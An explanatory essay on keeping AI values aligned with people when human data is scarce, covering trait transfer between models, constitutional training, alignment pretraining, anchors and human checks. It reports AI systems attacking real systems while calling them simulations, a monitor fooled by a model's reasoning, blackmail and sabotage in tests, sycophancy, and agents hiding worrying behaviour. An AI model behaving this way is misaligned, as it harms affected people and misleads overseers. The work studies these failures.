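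In 2026, Anthropic investigated more serious incidents, in which its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. A configuration error had connected the exercises to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When Anthropic later tested an automated monitor on the incident, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning.

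Anthropic could not trace this biased reasoning to one cause in training. Examples appeared in RL transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, so the company thinks its RL environments don't directly reward the habit. Adding more alignment exercises to RL reduced it. This suggests that too little alignment training contributed, but doesn't prove it, because the exercises could have reduced the habit even if something else caused it.

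### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before. Misalignment could spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

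The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model, or at least the same starting weights. Call those weights θ₀, and suppose that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d, where the small change d gives it the trait. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by

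s = η · JᵀJd,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · s = η · ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least doesn't move away from them, whatever the inputs are about. If the student and teacher have different base models, the same weight can have a different function in each, so the student can match the teacher's outputs without acquiring the trait.

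A model that trains on its own output meets this condition because it has the same base as its earlier versions. If one version became misaligned after learning to cheat, its puzzles and solutions might pass the misalignment on even after a filter had removed every visible cheat. Cloud and colleagues tested imitation of a teacher, not self-play with a checker, so the effect could be weaker in self-play. A faulty reward might create the trait, but passing it on requires neither a faulty reward nor a lack of human data. Text written by people, or by a model with a different base, should not carry the trait in this hidden way, though it can still teach bad behavior through its visible content.

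## Ways to keep values tied to people when human data is scarce

Fresh human data could stop hidden traits from passing from one version of a model to the next, but developers have to know what to put in it. Developers can use a checker to see whether training is working for skills, but no simulator or proof checker scores whether people would endorse an outcome. For example, a hospital simulator can count how many patients recover, but it can't determine whether those patients would have agreed to let doctors lie to them to help them recover.

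### Choosing a character

Judging conduct may take far less human data than teaching a skill, so the shortage may matter less than it seems. A passenger who can't drive can still tell when a taxi driver is being reckless. A capable language model has also read enough about people to predict what most of them would call cruel or dishonest. If it can already write as a patient teacher or a swindler, human data only has to select a character rather than create one.

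If there are 1,000 possible characters and each yes-or-no question to a person rules out half of those that remain, ten answers are enough to find the right one. But no number of answers will separate two characters that behave identically in every case people check and differ only in one that nobody thought of.

Understanding values doesn't guarantee acting on them either. A good swindler has to know exactly what honesty looks like.

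### Rewards that users can correct

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the measured consequences of their actions, but no single measurement captures everything a user wants. They propose a second neural network that produces the reward. It receives the user's messages and signals from the world, and combines the signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The network is then adjusted using the user's reports of satisfaction.

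If x stands for the measured signals, w for the reward network's weights and U for the user's satisfaction, training has two levels:

- The agent looks for the policy π_w that earns the highest average reward R_w(x).
- The trainer looks for the weights w whose policy π_w produces the highest average U.

Suppose the reward at first counts only steps, and the agent pesters a user with a sprained ankle to keep walking. The user complains, and the network learns to account for pain. A few complaints could redirect much of the agent's practice, so Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

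Silver and Sutton give the same answer to the thought experiment about an AI that turns all of the Earth's resources into paperclips. They argue that people would become concerned long before that happened, and the reward network could respond. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits a loophole, but concede that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

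Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2025 reply that their essay does not solve the technical alignment problem of giving an agent the motives its designers intend. In the paperclip example, an agent that aims to make paperclips will make fewer if people change its reward, so it does better by hiding anything that would worry people. If it aims to satisfy the user instead, it can succeed through flattery or deception.

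A milder failure of this kind has already happened. According to the forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company had to withdraw an update. The withdrawal supports Silver and Sutton's view that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, but OpenAI could see the problem and had full control of the model. Silver and Sutton warn that agents acting alone for long periods will give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

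### Written principles and AI feedback

Users' ratings show what pleased them, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Developers can instead write down the conduct they want and have a model apply it. Anthropic introduced this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) summarises its two stages. In the first, a model criticises its own answers against written principles and revises them, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. In the second, a model evaluates answers against the principles, and its judgements serve as the reward for RL.

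Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, and the model gives instructions. If the model is then asked whether its answer respects privacy, it may identify the problem and suggest talking to the partner instead. Like other forms of self-improvement, the method depends on the model being better at judging answers than at producing them.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution listed principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Fortune (2026). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a long document that explains the reasons for the company's values, because it expects broad principles to generalise better than rules followed mechanically. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic data and rank responses, and keeps a few absolute prohibitions,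 such as one on helping with biological weapons.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons matter. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional scenarios in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model took the harmful action 22% of the time on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different kinds of data.

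| Training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data was the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Claude wrote both the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this final rewrite, the model still took the harmful action 19% of the time, so most of the benefit came from applying the written principles.

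People contributed little new text to this process beyond the constitution and some instructions. But Claude had already learned from human feedback, so the experiment doesn't show that a model without that training could apply the constitution equally well.

A model also has to interpret the principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* examined how twelve leading models handled cases where principles conflict, and found contradictions and ambiguities in the developers' specifications. An AI grader will settle such cases by its own interpretation, which training will then teach to other models. A grader and the model it trains could share a moral blind spot, just as two copies of KataGo could both overlook the danger to a ring of stones.

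Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score answers in RL. This worked even worse than asking a language model whether the AI had behaved well, because the preference model was poorly calibrated for this kind of dilemma. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in RL environments that encourage it.

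### Documents about good conduct

Developers can also try to influence a model's values before it becomes an assistant. They generate documents about AIs that behave well and add them to pretraining, or to midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and chose well. Each model then had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On scenarios the documents hadn't covered, the figures were 40% and 6%.

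These were simple two-option questions, and the researchers didn't test whether the effect would survive RL with a checker. Other studies have since added documents of several kinds and continued training afterwards:

- Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In the best case these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.
- OpenAI's March 2026 experiment took its documents from the *Alignment Pretraining* collection and used a model similar to o4-mini.
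- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that favoured animal welfare.
- Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships.

| Study | Later training | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Fine-tuning and preference training | 9% bad choices, compared with 34% without the documents |
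| Kutasov and colleagues | RL that rewarded harmless behaviour | Improvement persisted |
| OpenAI | RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning | Little consistent difference outside multiple-choice questions |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5,000 unrelated instruction examples | Advantage over question-and-answer training disappeared |
| Baines and colleagues | RL without written reasoning, on tasks that the charter and profit-seeking solved equally well | 8-point advantage, compared with 34 points after fine-tuning |

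The effects seem to last best when later training also rewards good conduct, though this is tentative because the studies used different models, documents and tests. It suggests that the persistence Kutasov and colleagues found is weak evidence about whether the effects would survive training on self-generated experience in mathematics or coding, where the checker doesn't measure conduct.

The content of the documents may also matter less than it seems. In OpenAI's experiment, documents about badly behaved AIs raised scores on the chat-based tests about as much as documents about well-behaved ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment a more prominent idea for the model, which RL could then build on.

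The model trained on the 3,000 documents about animals initially scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for the model trained on questions and answers. This wasn't a fair comparison of the two formats, because the first model learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. It is more informative that the first model lost its lead after further training that had nothing to do with animals.

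### Why a few examples can outweigh many documents

Baines and colleagues' experiment shows that very little contrary evidence can override a value. Their charter divides work among crews by skill, specialty and how much work each has had, and never mentions price. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. It then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. In a later test where the two choices differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

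The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the right answer was the profitable crew even though the charter favoured another. After training, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recalled the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as the model trained without those 164 examples.

A simple calculation suggests why so few examples were enough. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they don't help the model distinguish them. Suppose a profit-seeker picks the cheaper crew 90% of the time when the motives conflict, and a charter-follower does so 10% of the time. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds of profit-seeking by nine. Even if the documents had initially made charter-following a million times more likely, seven examples would reverse the odds. Neural networks don't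 follow this calculation exactly, but the same reasoning could apply to RL. Honest and dishonest models may earn the same reward on most tasks, so a few tasks where cheating earns more could determine which kind training favours.

Some versions of the experiment also show that knowing a value doesn't guarantee acting on it. After RL with written reasoning, models often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, to narrow down the options, and then chose the profitable crew.

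### How far a small anchor reaches

A few decisive examples can also move a model towards the values people want. When Baines and colleagues trained another model on documents about profit-seeking, replacing 2% of its examples with ones that favoured the charter cut its profitable choices from 92% to 46%. This gives some hope that a small, carefully kept set of human judgements could anchor a model's values, much as half an hour of human driving helped anchor self-play to the conventions of the road. Developers could check every example in such a set and keep the set separate from anything a model had written.

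But driving is a favourable case, because a simulated car always chooses from the same range of steering and speed, and a new junction usually resembles one in the recordings. Values, by contrast, have to cover actions nobody considered when the examples were collected.

An anchor policy assigns probabilities in unfamiliar situations even if it has learned nothing relevant. Suppose an agent could copy itself to another company's server, and the anchor, whose training included nothing similar, gives copying and not copying 50% each. The penalty used in the driving study, KL(τ‖π), is then 1.61 both for a policy that refuses 99% of the time and for one that copies itself 99% of the time. It pushes both policies towards 50% and doesn't favour the right choice.

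Claude 4 had a similar problem. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but as an agent the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. They think it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. The model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests when they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations, even though the tools were never useful for the tasks. The variety of situations in an anchor may therefore matter as much as its size.

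Baines and colleagues tested whether a model would extend its values to cases without demonstrations. They divided the charter into seven rules, trained models on correct examples of five, and taught the other two only through the documents. The models learned the five rules fully. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't read the documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without giving worked examples.

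Jagadeesh and colleagues had more success with familiar traits such as honesty. A model trained on these traits without any examples from health or science still improved on health tests. The training also made models harder to push towards harmful behaviour, but they remained just as responsive to instructions that improved their health advice.

These results may differ because pretraining data contains many examples of honesty, whereas the charter was invented for the experiment. If so, a small amount of human data could generalize well to new situations that call for familiar virtues, but poorly to choices on which people have no settled views.

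### People as a continuing check

When examples don't show how to handle a new situation, people can judge it as it arises. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems that serve human purposes will always need some human judgement. In the paper, "anchor" means any point where outside information or human-authorised standards enter a system, a broader sense than in "anchor policy".

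Their argument starts with two runs of an agent that leave identical records, although the agent drifted from its goal in only one. A monitor that has only the record must classify both runs the same way, so it will be wrong about one. Adding more monitors that use the same record doesn't help. Similarly, a bibliography alone isn't enough to tell whether a cited paper exists, so the paper has to be looked up.

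Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will keep its goal forever. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Since no test before release can cover every case, some checks have to happen while the system is running.

They estimate how far apart those checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, and a designer wants a whole stretch of steps to be correct with probability at least τ, the longest acceptable stretch is

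L\* = ⌊ ln τ / ln p ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p at 0.95 and τ at 0.5, a check is due every 13 steps. With p at 0.99, it is due every 68, so a more reliable agent needs less supervision.

The reliability of the checks matters too. A 100-step task with p at 0.95 needs eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error with probability 0.99 and never spoils correct work, the chance that any check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%. If the probability of correction is 0.8, that limit rises to 56%. Human checks can't be assumed to reach 0.99. Li and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

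The formula is also hard to apply to values, because whether a step is correct depends on whether people would endorse it. Measuring p therefore requires the same human judgement that the formula is supposed to help ration.

The argument about identical records proves only that a monitor may need outside information, which a library catalogue can supply as well as a person can. People are essential for a different reason. Li and colleagues consider only systems that serve human purposes, and they hold that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and change those purposes. This is largely a claim about who should be in charge, so it doesn't settle how much human data a system needs. They propose that machines do most routine checking while people focus on contested goals, exceptions that automatic safeguards can't handle, and decisions for which someone must be answerable.

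### Whose values a small anchor carries

Human judgement is also an imperfect guide. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. Text about AI can cause problems too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing most discussion of AI from the training data reduced bad choices from 45% to 31% on one set of scenarios and from 40% to 22% on another. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's blackmail came from expectations it learned from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

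Most people probably think those influences were harmful, but people disagree about many other values, including how much animals matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh changed a model's answers about animals, at least temporarily, with a few thousand documents from an inexpensive language model. They warn that the same technique can instil undesirable values, and call for developers to disclose such interventions and involve many groups in choosing which values to encode.

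Leading developers currently make most of these choices themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out Anthropic's own intentions, and the company's staff wrote it with help from several Claude models. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose the traits in their work as a starting point for research, and they say that deciding which values AI should ultimately have requires deliberation across society.

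When a method needs little human data, it matters more who supplies that data. A constitution or a few thousand examples can reflect the values of only a handful of people, while the trillions of words in pretraining data reflect the values of a great many, though unevenly and by accident.
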